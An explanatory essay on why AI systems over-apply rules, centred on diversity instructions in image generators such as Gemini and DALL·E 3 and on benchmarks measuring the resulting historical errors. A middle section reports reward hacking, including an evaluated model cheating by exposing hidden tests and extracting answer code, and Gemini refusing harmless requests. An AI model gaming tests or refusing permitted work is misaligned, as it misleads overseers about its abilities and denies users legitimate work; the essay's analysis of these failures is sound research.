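# Why AI models apply explicit rules where their designers did not intend

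## What it means to apply a rule beyond its intended scope

Developers often steer an AI model by giving it a rule in ordinary language. They can't foresee every request the rule will apply to, and they would have exempted some of them. For example, a developer might instruct an image generator to vary the ethnicity of the people it draws. If a user then asked for a picture of German soldiers in 1943, the generator could return a group in Wehrmacht uniform that includes a Black man and an East Asian woman. This follows the wording of the rule, which covers all people. But the developer intended the rule for requests that leave ethnicity open, such as "a doctor", and the date and army in this request had already settled it. Google's Gemini app produced similar pictures in February 2024, including the Black, Asian and Middle Eastern Nazi soldiers that GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race*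 describes.

Over-application is the error of applying a rule in a case where its author would not want it applied. Language models make this error with instructions about tone, format, caution, and much else. How a rule gets into a model helps explain why the error occurs.

### How a rule reaches a model

A language model takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece. When someone types a request into a chatbot, the model usually also receives a system prompt, which is text the developer has placed before the request and which applies to the whole conversation. It might contain the product's name, the date, a preferred tone and a list of things to do or avoid. The developer writes it once, and the same text accompanies every request, whether for a birthday poem or tax advice. Ordinarily, no separate program picks out the lines relevant to each request, so any such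 sorting happens inside the model as it produces its answer.

Prediction alone would not make a model follow those lines. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduces two outputs that illustrate this. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, OpenAI's GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. That is a reasonable prediction, since questions often come in lists. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered with a paragraph of shoplifting tips. It had learned to respond to a request but evidently had not learned when to decline one.

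Two kinds of further training produce this change. The first is instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on instructions paired with responses that carry them out. After enough pairs, the model becomes likely to continue text that contains an instruction by carrying it out.

The second is reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score, called the reward signal, may come from automatic tests when the output is computer code, while in conversation it often comes from a model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that learning the score from people is attractive because judging whether an outcome is good is often easier than specifying it in advance. The scores are still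 stand-ins, however. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives the usual examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code.

A developer can check the wording of a system prompt, but a behaviour that a model learned from a reward signal has no wording, so the developer can find its limits only by observing what the model does.

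### Written scope and intended scope

A rule specifies an action and the cases in which to take it. Its written scope, *W*, is the set of cases it covers as worded, and its intended scope, *I*, is the set of cases in which its author would want it applied. Suppose the image developer's rule is "When the user asks for a picture of people, vary their ethnicity." *W* contains every request for a picture of people, but *I* is smaller. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google's account of the Gemini pictures, gives examples of requests inside and outside *I*. *I* includes requests for football players or someone walking a dog, since a user who asks for these may well want a range of people, but excludes requests for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in particular cultural or historical settings.

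Over-application, in its typical form, is a case in *W* but not in *I* where the model acts. Under-application is a case in *I* where the model does not act. Neither set need contain the other, so there are four kinds of case:

| Request | In *W*? | In *I*? | If the model varies ethnicity | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football players | Yes | Yes | Correct | Under-application |
| German soldiers in 1943 | Yes | No | Over-application | What the author wanted, against the wording |
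| A busy street market | No | Yes | What the author wanted, beyond the wording | Under-application |
| An empty mountain lake | No | No | Over-application (the model adds people) | Correct |

The table includes the street market because the user never mentioned people, although the picture will be full of them. A model that kept strictly to the wording would fail in that case and in the soldiers case, because following the wording literally gives the right result only where *W* and *I* agree.

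*I* is less definite than *W* because authors seldom work it out beforehand. It consists of the answers they would give if someone showed them each case, and they would hesitate over some cases, such as a king in a fantasy game with a vaguely medieval European setting. A claim that a model over-applied a rule is therefore safest where the author, or practically anyone, would immediately give the same answer.

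### Where the error comes from

The author may have written the wrong *W*, as in the account of the German soldiers above. There, the model applied the rule as worded, and the wording covered cases the developer had not thought of.

Second, the wording may be fine, but the model may misjudge whether a case falls under it. Suppose the developer adds "unless the request already settles it". A user asks for the crew of a Norwegian whaling ship in 1890, and the model treats the request as open. Both *W* and *I* exclude this request, but the model applies the rule anyway and gets the picture wrong. The model could also make the opposite error by taking "football players" to be a historical request and not applying the rule.

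Training can give a rule a scope that nobody specified. Shah and colleagues showed this in a simulated grid world, where an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps and then ran it for 200 steps. In the longer run, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. The reward did not favour shields for their own sake. But monsters had almost always been present during training, so an agent that always gathered shields did almost as well as one that gathered them only when there were monsters. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not develop the habit.

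Examples can have this effect even when they accompany a correctly worded instruction. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it tended to ask "What's 6?" The instruction ruled out that question, but the model's behaviour fitted a wider rule suggested by the dialogues, in which a question always came before the answer. The examples in the prompt were enough to teach this wider rule without any retraining.

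Shah and colleagues also borrow terms that closely fit these distinctions. The ideal objective is what the designers wish for, the design objective is the blueprint they actually use, and the revealed objective describes what the system does. For a verbal rule, *I* belongs to the ideal objective and *W* to the design objective. A wrong *W* is a gap between these two, while misjudgement and stray training are gaps between the design objective and the revealed objective. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had earlier sorted safety problems into specification and robustness problems, which is roughly the same division.

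A single bad output is rarely enough to tell which of these happened. The whaling crew could come from a careless rule, which would need rewording; a careful rule that the model misread, which would mean improving its judgement of cases; or a habit left over from training, which would mean changing what it trains on. Raghavan's explanation for Gemini, that Google's "tuning" failed to account for cases that should not show a range, is compatible with more than one of these causes.

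### Specification gaming

Before chatbots were common, researchers had named a closely related failure "specification gaming". Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their post gathers examples from reinforcement learning, and the best known is a boat race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the original account of an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they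 reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players.

Current models do this in far more elaborate ways, which can make their abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it submitted intermediate work with hidden code that exposed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving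 them out gives 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The scarcity of long tasks is part of the problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

### Is over-application a kind of specification gaming?

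The picture of the soldiers fits the wording of the definition of specification gaming, because it follows the instruction to vary ethnicity to the letter without producing the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues describe one of their cases in terms of scope. An agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The specification was "too broad" because it left out further criteria, which means that *W* was larger than *I*. Rogero uses the neighbouring term, reward hacking, more broadly. He counts the boat, and also a habit of mentioning goblins that ChatGPT models acquired in training. He holds that reward hacking doesn't require reinforcement learning, so long as one measure stands in for another. His example is a system trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia, which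 learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common.

The case against calling the soldier pictures *reward gaming* starts with how the boat was trained. Training tried many behaviours and kept whatever raised the score, so it was likely to find any gap between the score and the race. A model drawing soldiers receives no points for the picture and gains nothing from the gap between the rule and its purpose. On this view, the term should be kept for the dangers of optimising a proxy reward, which is how *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses it.

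Some evidence favours distinguishing over-applying a rule from cheating. METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that the task disallows, so a model can cheat by breaking its written instructions in pursuit of a score, whereas a model that over-applies a rule errs by following its instructions. The two also seem to respond differently to plainly worded requests. Rogero reproduces results from tests that METR published in 2025, in which models hacked the reward in 80 percent of attempts under the original instructions. The rate was 95 percent when the prompt also asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70 percent when it added "Please do not reward hack". Rogero gives no sample sizes, so the differences may be noise, but no wording brought the rate near zero. By contrast, whoever wrote the rule about ethnicity could exempt historical subjects and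 expect some effect. METR does believe, however, that the exact phrasing of a task can influence how often models cheat.

Greater capability may also have opposite effects. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better learning algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, which a weaker one would miss. But a better language model should be more likely to notice that "1943" answers the question of ethnicity.

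The disagreement is about whether the definition requires something that optimises against the specification. The one-sentence definition does not mention this, but nearly all the accompanying examples include it. The case is mixed if training rewarded a model for visibly complying with every instruction in front of it. Optimisation then exploited a gap between compliance and helpfulness before anyone asked for a picture of a soldier. "Specification gaming" would describe that training well, but the individual picture only indirectly.

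Shah and colleagues use a separate term, goal misgeneralisation, for cases where the feedback in training was correct, but the model competently pursues another goal that happened to fit the training cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example of an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level.

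## How an added diversity term produced the wrong pictures

Several image generators have made the kind of error behind the pictures of German soldiers. In the best-documented cases, the error began in prompt rewriting, a step in which software or a language model changes the user's request before the image model receives it. OpenAI put its rule about varying the people shown into this step, and Google seems to have done the same.

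### From request to picture

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that when a ChatGPT user requests an image, the language model GPT-4 writes the prompt for the image generator, DALL·E 3, and adds detail if the request is vague. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, documentation for developers using DALL·E 3 on Azure, gives an example in which "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The user had mentioned none of these, but a picture of Seattle needs some details, and few users would object to these.

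DALL·E 3 learned from images paired with captions, so it treats the whole paragraph as a description of the picture to make. The paragraph doesn't mark which words came from the user and which came from GPT-4. If a user asks for German soldiers in 1943 and GPT-4 adds "of diverse ethnicities", the image model receives the same text it would get from someone who wanted that picture, perhaps for an alternate-history novel. It could avoid the mistake only by ignoring part of its prompt, and OpenAI had built it to follow captions more faithfully than its predecessor did. GPT-4 therefore has to apply the rule only where it fits, because the image model lacks the information to correct a mistake.

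An added word can also change more than the person it describes. In one of OpenAI's examples, adding "Japanese" to a prompt for an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park changed both his ethnicity and the blurred scene behind him. In another, a woman plays the violin beside a guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist looked Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. Describing the guitarist as African did not have this effect.

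Developers accept such risks because image models without any correction tend to show a narrow range of people. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial of DALL·E 3 and found that the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. Much of this comes from the training images, but better ones cost money. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* mentions that Adobe paid photographers to take thousands of photos for its generator, Firefly. Adding words to a request to vary the people shown, which is called a diversity intervention, is much cheaper. It also helps because a chatbot often doesn't know who is using it or whom they expect to see, and a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits the user at the first attempt.

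### The condition in DALL·E 2

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. OpenAI said it applied when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", but did not explain how it worked. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Readers cannot tell from this ratio how many users said so before or after. The ratio also measures only the improvement OpenAI was looking for, so it would be just as high if the technique had made pictures of medieval kings inaccurate.

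Users found out how it worked almost immediately. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes a test that Twitter user Andy Baio posted on the day of the announcement. Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022).

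These requests revealed the added word because they ended where the text of the sign should have begun. An image model normally turns a word such as "black" into a feature of the person, and someone looking at the picture can't tell whether the prompt contained the word or the model happened to draw a Black woman. But if the software attached "black" to the end of Zhang's request, the image model received "a person holding a sign that says black" and wrote the word on the sign. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely include coherent text unless it is in the prompt, so coincidence is unlikely. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that when a request described a generic person and left out race or gender, the system added them "with weights based on the world's population".

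Zhang's request was within the rule's intended scope. The person with the sign could have been anyone, so a Black woman was a good result. The sign was wrong because the added word affected it as well as the person. Another of his requests, for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a text sign, is closer to over-application because a stick figure has no ethnicity to vary. He got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

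For historical pictures, the more serious fault was in the condition. OpenAI's rule did have one, and by its terms a request for "a Black woman firefighter" would not have triggered the technique. But a request can omit words for race and gender without leaving them open. "German soldiers in 1943" and "a Viking crew" contain no word for race, so a check for missing words would send both to the rewriter along with "firefighter". *W* then contains every request about people that lacks a word for race or gender, while *I* contains only those whose other words leave race or gender open. Both sets include "firefighter" and "CEO", the other example OpenAI gave, and a developer testing the rule would probably try requests like these.

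OpenAI did not publish the check, so it may have been better than this. But Baio's result is evidence against that, because the technique seems to have applied to "A sign that spells", which does not mention a person.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They mean this mainly as political criticism of a company that preferred a quick technical fix. In practice, the intervention also did not change what the image model itself produced when asked for a firefighter, so users still got the old default whenever a request should have triggered the condition but did not.

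### Groups and individuals in DALL·E 3

GPT-4 could understand a request far better than a check for missing words could, and OpenAI had ChatGPT transform a prompt only if it was "ungrounded", OpenAI's term for a prompt that does not specify its subject well enough. The rewriter still made errors in both directions. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes, where they stood among the potato citizens. OpenAI calls this "over-grounding" and encountered it especially in early versions. OpenAI also found that a request for two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs saying "we the people" could bypass the intervention.

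OpenAI had a better rewriter available than the one it launched. OpenAI scored several configurations on how closely they matched its ideal behaviour, though the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The system scored 60.8 before OpenAI tuned the instructions and 64.0 afterwards. When a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompt a second time, the score rose to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience.

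What the tuned instructions looked like is less certain. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* prints a text that ChatGPT gave to users who asked for it. The same text appeared for different accounts, which suggests that the model did not invent it, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. A user quotes a slightly different version in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*

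In The Decoder's version, the rule opens with "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people" and requires GPT-4 to specify a descent and a gender for each person. GPT-4 should adjust only human descriptions, leave the origins of fictional characters alone, preserve the intent of the request and use the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. None of these limits mentions history. To exempt soldiers in 1943, GPT-4 would have had to rely on the instruction to preserve intent or on another to make choices "grounded in reality". The example for the second instruction is that people in the same occupation should not all share a gender or race, which would, if anything, lead GPT-4 to vary the soldiers.

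Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, an article for the Brookings Institution, tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024. They compared their requests with the rewritten text and the pictures:

| Request | Typical rewritten text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a group of rich people" | "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion | Slightly fewer than half of 20 showed some diversity |
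| "rich people" | "elegant men and women" in a ballroom, with no mention of diversity | A set of 10 generally lacked diversity |
| "a successful person" | A person in a tailored suit in a modern office, with no ethnicity, gender or age | All 20 appeared to show a young white man |

None of the three requests specifies ethnicity, so the rule's author would want variety each time. "A group of" seems to have triggered the added term, although those words hardly change what the user is asking for. This fits the unconfirmed instruction, which allows "diverse" only for larger groups. But that instruction also requires a descent and a gender for each person, and the rewritten text for "a successful person" contained neither. OpenAI may have changed the instruction by then, or GPT-4 may not have followed it. Microsoft's documentation also warns that the rewriting varies between attempts, so a user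 could send the same request twice and get the added term only once.

The rewriter only partly explains the last row. It supplied the office and the suit, and the image model filled in the rest the same way 20 times. When Baum and Villasenor added "diverse and representative" to their prompts, the pictures showed more diversity. The image model could evidently draw a wider range of people but needed words in the prompt to do so.

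Twenty pictures per request can be enough to show a pattern, but they are too few to measure it precisely. Later figures in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) support the contrast between individuals and groups. Of the individuals that DALL·E 3 drew, 90 percent were classed as "white", against 81 percent for groups. The addendum also reports a test of requests that already determine which attributes the people should have, such as "The founding fathers", where DALL·E 3 matched the expected attributes 92 percent of the time.

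The results show that the instruction was applied too little to "a successful person", too much to potatoes, and probably too much in at least some of the 8 percent of historical or otherwise settled cases that DALL·E 3 got wrong. A developer can't fix both errors by making the instruction stronger or weaker. A stronger instruction would improve the pictures of a successful person but add more people who don't belong to pictures of the founding fathers, and a weaker one would do the reverse.

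Even a rewriter that correctly identified every open request would need a standard for how much variety to add. DALL·E 2 used the world's population as its standard, but Baum and Villasenor point out that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik needs a different mix of people from one in Tokyo. In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's default might not match the demographics of any particular culture or region.

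### Gemini and the dispute over Google's explanation

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, posts on X drew attention to the pictures of soldiers. Users also had trouble getting any pictures of white people. Stratechery, a technology newsletter cited by Platformer, noted that Gemini seemed to refuse every attempt to generate images of white men. On Wednesday 21 February, Google's communications team wrote on X that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Google paused pictures of people the next day and published Raghavan's account on Friday. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, later said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Baum and Villasenor mention that Meta's generator, Imagine, drew similar criticism for racially diverse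 pictures of the US founding fathers.

Raghavan gives two causes. The first is that the tuning did not allow for cases like the soldiers, which would produce wrong pictures. The second is that the model became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it misread as sensitive, which would leave the user with no picture. Platformer, writing before Raghavan's post, had traced the refusals to prompt rewriting instead.

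It is uncertain how closely Gemini resembled DALL·E 3. Platformer reports that Gemini rewrote requests to add diversity, but Raghavan does not mention rewriting. His word "tuning" could mean changed instructions, further training or both. He also doesn't quote any instructions, so any text that users obtained by asking Gemini for its instructions is unconfirmed, and a chatbot can make up plausible instructions.

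Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, looked for the cause in how Google planned the product. In an essay for TIME, she argues that things go wrong when an organisation treats all use cases as one or never models them. A team that worked through the foreseeable uses of an image generator would have found that some people want historical pictures and others want a varied cast, and could then have built a component to tell these requests apart. She thinks Google's developers foresaw that the generator might show too many white people and probably added a component to show darker skin tones, but did not prepare in the same way for requests for historical pictures. She guesses that the staff who were best at foreseeing such uses had too little influence.

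Mitchell was an outsider to the project, and her dispute with Google is some reason for caution, but her description of the missing step is close to Raghavan's. He says the tuning overlooked certain cases, and she offers a reason why nobody had supplied them. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, similarly told Platformer that he thought the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that the people at Google probably had neither the time nor the resources to do it.

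Google's account explains the refusals less fully. Raghavan writes that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group, but he does not explain how the model became more cautious or why it refused so many requests for white people. General caution should have affected requests for other groups about equally. A rule against narrow representation, applied when users explicitly asked for one group, would better explain the imbalance, but the post provides no evidence for or against this.

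The post also doesn't explain how Google failed to notice. A few dozen requests for historical figures would have exposed the first fault. A tester could have found the second by requesting the same picture of a white family and a Black family. The general danger was already public, since OpenAI had published the potato kings more than four months earlier. Perhaps Google did not run such tests, as one would expect from Mitchell's account. Staff may also have seen some of these pictures and considered them acceptable. Platformer took Google's first statement as a strong sign that the refusals were a bug rather than a policy. That reading is reasonable, but Google would have to release the instruction and its pre-launch test results to settle the matter.

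### Image models since the pause

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in stages. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced the feature for paying users, at first only in English, with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google wrote that it had made technical improvements, improved its evaluation sets, and carried out red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It described no change to the diversity instruction. PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that in October free users could generate other pictures with Imagen 3 but still not people. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found the feature on some free accounts in early 2025, about a year after the pause.

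OpenAI meanwhile changed how its generator worked. In March 2025, it released 4o image generation, which is part of the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT rather than a separate system like DALL·E. OpenAI expected the model to draw on everything it knows when it makes a picture. OpenAI's addendum compares the two generators on requests that leave attributes open and on requests that have settled them:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
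|---|---|---|
| Open requests for individuals: share classed as white | 90% | 67% |
| Open requests for groups: share classed as white | 81% | 64% |
| Open requests for individuals: share classed as male | 86% | 79% |
| Settled requests: match with the expected attributes | 92% | 97% |

Variety increased for requests that allowed it, and accuracy increased for the rest. An instruction that only pushed harder for diversity would have improved the first three rows but worsened the last. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because OpenAI had changed both the model and its training. OpenAI also does not say how many requests the last row covers, and it considers that test saturated, so the test may be too easy to reveal the remaining errors.

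The last row excludes requests in which the user specifies the attributes. OpenAI expects the model to follow such requests even if the result is historically inaccurate. So the writer of the alternate-history novel should get the picture, while someone who only asks for the founding fathers should get a picture of the historical men.

Outside researchers have tested both errors too. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built a benchmark of 60 subjects called DivBench. Twenty of them, such as "farmer", leave gender and ethnicity open. Another 20 have a fixed gender, such as "pope", and the last 20 a fixed race, such as "samurai". The researchers generated 100 images per subject and used a vision-language model to label the people in them. They then calculated two scores:

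- Precision is the share of the labels in the pictures that are correct for the subject. It falls when women appear among the popes, so low precision indicates over-application.
- Recall is the share of the correct labels that appear in the pictures. It falls when every farmer is a Western man, so low recall indicates under-application.

Nearly all the models had high precision, but their recall varied widely. Imagen 3, DALL·E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion showed too little variety. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, varied people where it should not have, but it had the best recall. It also had the best combined score because the benchmark weights the two errors equally, though a history teacher might weight them very differently. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable, since it lists "olympic medal winner" among the subjects with a fixed race. Another benchmark, DoFaiR,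 focuses on historical accuracy.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steered pictures towards random genders and ethnicities, whatever the prompt, and it altered subjects such as the pope. The other two first had a language model complete a sentence several times about which genders and ethnicities a subject could have, then took the majority answer. One method used that answer to steer the image model, while the other wrote it into the prompt. Writing it into the prompt gave the best precision and recall. Prompt rewriting can therefore work well if the rewriter first determines what the request leaves open, which a check for missing words does not do.

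Tests in 2026 mostly found that models applied diversity too little. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four plain requests, including "a person, photorealistic". Each model received each request 400 times, for a total of 3,200 pictures. More than 96 percent of the results showed people who appeared white. Gemini's people were more often female and GPT's more often male. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures with census data and found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20 percent when requests named an occupation.

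Balestri's result is far from the 67 percent that OpenAI reported for 4o image generation, but the two tests used different models and requests. Balestri also used developer interfaces from Google and OpenAI's partner Microsoft, so the pictures may not reflect any rewriting of requests in the consumer apps. The study did not test historical requests, but its results suggest a reason to be careful with studies that do. A model that draws white people by default will usually get the founding fathers right without using the historical context. High precision on historical requests is therefore good evidence of judgement only when the same model also draws a diverse range of people when asked for farmers.

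OpenAI has published less on this question for its newest image models than it did in 2025. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports how often the system blocks sexual, hateful, violent and other prohibited images, but includes no test of demographic variety or historical accuracy.

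## Measuring what an unconditional diversity instruction costs

A picture from ChatGPT or Gemini depends on the developer's rule, the prompt rewriter and the image model, so researchers can't tell from a wrong picture how much of the error comes from the rule. They can isolate the rule's effect by sending the same request with and without an added diversity phrase. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for historical subjects in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, using phrases that make no exception for history.

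### The DoFaiR benchmark

Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a group that took part in it. It also records which race or gender made up most of the group and which others were present. To build the benchmark, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o list famous events from different periods and cultures, with three roles for each. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about who had filled each role, and GPT-4o labelled the cases from those passages.

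Two people checked the labels of 130 cases and found about 93 percent of them correct. The error rate of about 7 percent is nearly as large as some of the effects the benchmark measures. The same labels apply with and without the phrase, so the comparison still holds, but the absolute scores are less trustworthy.

Wan and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They could not include Gemini, because Google had paused its pictures of people. They asked each model to show the faces of representative people in the role, first plainly and then with each of two phrases:

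- The "diverse groups" phrase, adapted from a 2023 paper by Bianchi and colleagues, asks for people "from diverse gender / racial groups".
- The "irrespective" phrase adds "if all individuals can be" in the role, irrespective of their gender or of their skin colour or race. Its source is the work behind Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *ENTIGEN*, a dataset for measuring how such additions change the diversity of generated pictures.

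Earlier studies had found that phrases like these increase variety, but Wan and Chang reported in 2024 that a phrase could replace a stereotype with the opposite bias. Nobody had measured how the phrases affected pictures of particular historical events.

A classifier called FairFace found the faces in each picture and assigned each one to one of seven racial groups or two genders. Wan and colleagues then calculated four scores:

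- Dominant-group accuracy measures whether the most common group in the picture was also the most common in history.
- Presence accuracy is the share of all possible groups that the picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out.
- Presence F1 uses the same information but combines separate scores for the groups that were present and the groups that were absent.
- Excess diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the historical record, divided by the number of possible groups. The ideal is zero.

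Suppose only white men held a certain role, and the picture shows five white men, a Black man and an East Asian man. Dominant-group accuracy is 100 percent. Presence accuracy is 71 percent, because the picture correctly includes or leaves out five of the seven racial groups, and excess diversity is 29 percent. Most viewers would immediately call this picture wrong, so a drop of a few points in these scores can reflect an obvious change in the pictures.

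### What the phrases changed

The results for DALL·E 3 on race were:

| Request | Dominant-group accuracy | Presence accuracy | Presence F1 | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.38% | 64.90% | 60.03% | 18.98% |
| With "diverse groups" | 72.29% | 56.63% | 51.94% | 28.44% |
| With "irrespective" | 72.15% | 56.39% | 51.62% | 31.01% |

The plain pictures were wrong about 2.5 of the seven groups on average, and the pictures with either phrase were wrong about 3. Presence accuracy gives the total number of errors and excess diversity gives the surplus of wrong inclusions over omissions, so together they show which kind of error increased. Adding either phrase raised the number of groups shown that had not been there from about 1.9 per picture to 2.5 or 2.6, but only slightly reduced the number wrongly omitted, from about 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.4.

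The "irrespective" phrase begins with "if", and the clause that follows is false for many historical roles, which were not open to people of every race. A reader who took it as a condition would not vary the people in those pictures, but DALL·E 3 varied them at least as much as it did with the other phrase.

Even without a phrase, presence accuracy was poor. FairFace probably accounts for part of this, because a single misread face can add a group to the count. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may also have added some variety to the "plain" requests, since Wan and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's developer interface. But the rewriting is unlikely to be the main cause, because Stable Diffusion, which the researchers ran directly, scored about the same at 63.70 percent.

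Adding the phrases reduced Stable Diffusion's accuracy less than DALL·E 3's, to 58.56 percent with "diverse groups" and 60.79 percent with "irrespective". One plausible reason is that Stable Diffusion follows its prompts less closely, so the added phrases had less effect on its images.

More variety did not always make a picture less accurate. Adding a diversity phrase made DALL·E 3's pictures more diverse in 54.7 percent of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8 percent of those, or about a third of all race cases. For gender, diversity rose in 38.6 percent of cases, and accuracy fell in about two thirds of those. Some historical groups were mixed, so the phrase can correct pictures of them that were too uniform.

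### The headline percentages

Wan and colleagues summarise their results with two averages. The phrases increased the divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66 percent and reduced accuracy by 11.03 percent. The first figure is the mean of four relative increases, all for DALL·E 3:

| Test | Excess diversity, plain | With the phrase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, "diverse groups" | 18.98% | 28.44% | 50% |
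| Race, "irrespective" | 18.98% | 31.01% | 63% |
| Gender, "diverse groups" | 5.22% | 21.33% | 309% |
| Gender, "irrespective" | 5.22% | 21.13% | 305% |

The two gender rows dominate the mean because they start so low. Excess diversity rose by about 16 percentage points for gender and 11 for race, a much smaller contrast than the relative increases of 300 percent and 57 percent. The complaint about pictures like those of the German soldiers was about race, so quoting the mean of 181.66 percent for them overstates the measured effect threefold.

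One of the gender rows is also suspect. The four scores for DALL·E 3 with "diverse groups" match those for Stable Diffusion with the same phrase to two decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so someone probably copied a row into the wrong place. The revised preprint still contains the duplicate. The true scores for DALL·E 3 may be close to these, since its other gender row is similar. Without the suspect row, the mean increase is 139 percent.

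The paper presents 11.03 percent as an average fall, but the figure matches only the gender row, where presence accuracy fell from 78.36 to 69.72 percent with the "irrespective" phrase. The mean over all four rows is 11.35 percent, so the error makes little difference. Both headline figures are relative changes. In absolute terms, presence accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points on average.

None of this changes the direction of the result. All three accuracy scores fell in every comparison, for both models, both phrases, and both race and gender. The race rows for DALL·E 3 are the best single measure of how much the instruction reduces accuracy, because neither the duplicate nor the low baseline affects them.

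### Supplying the historical facts

Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy they call fact-augmented intervention. Before DALL·E 3 receives the request, a language model works out who took part in the event and adds this to the prompt, which still includes the diversity phrase. In one version, the language model relies on its own knowledge. In the other, it summarises information about race or gender from Wikipedia passages retrieved by a program.

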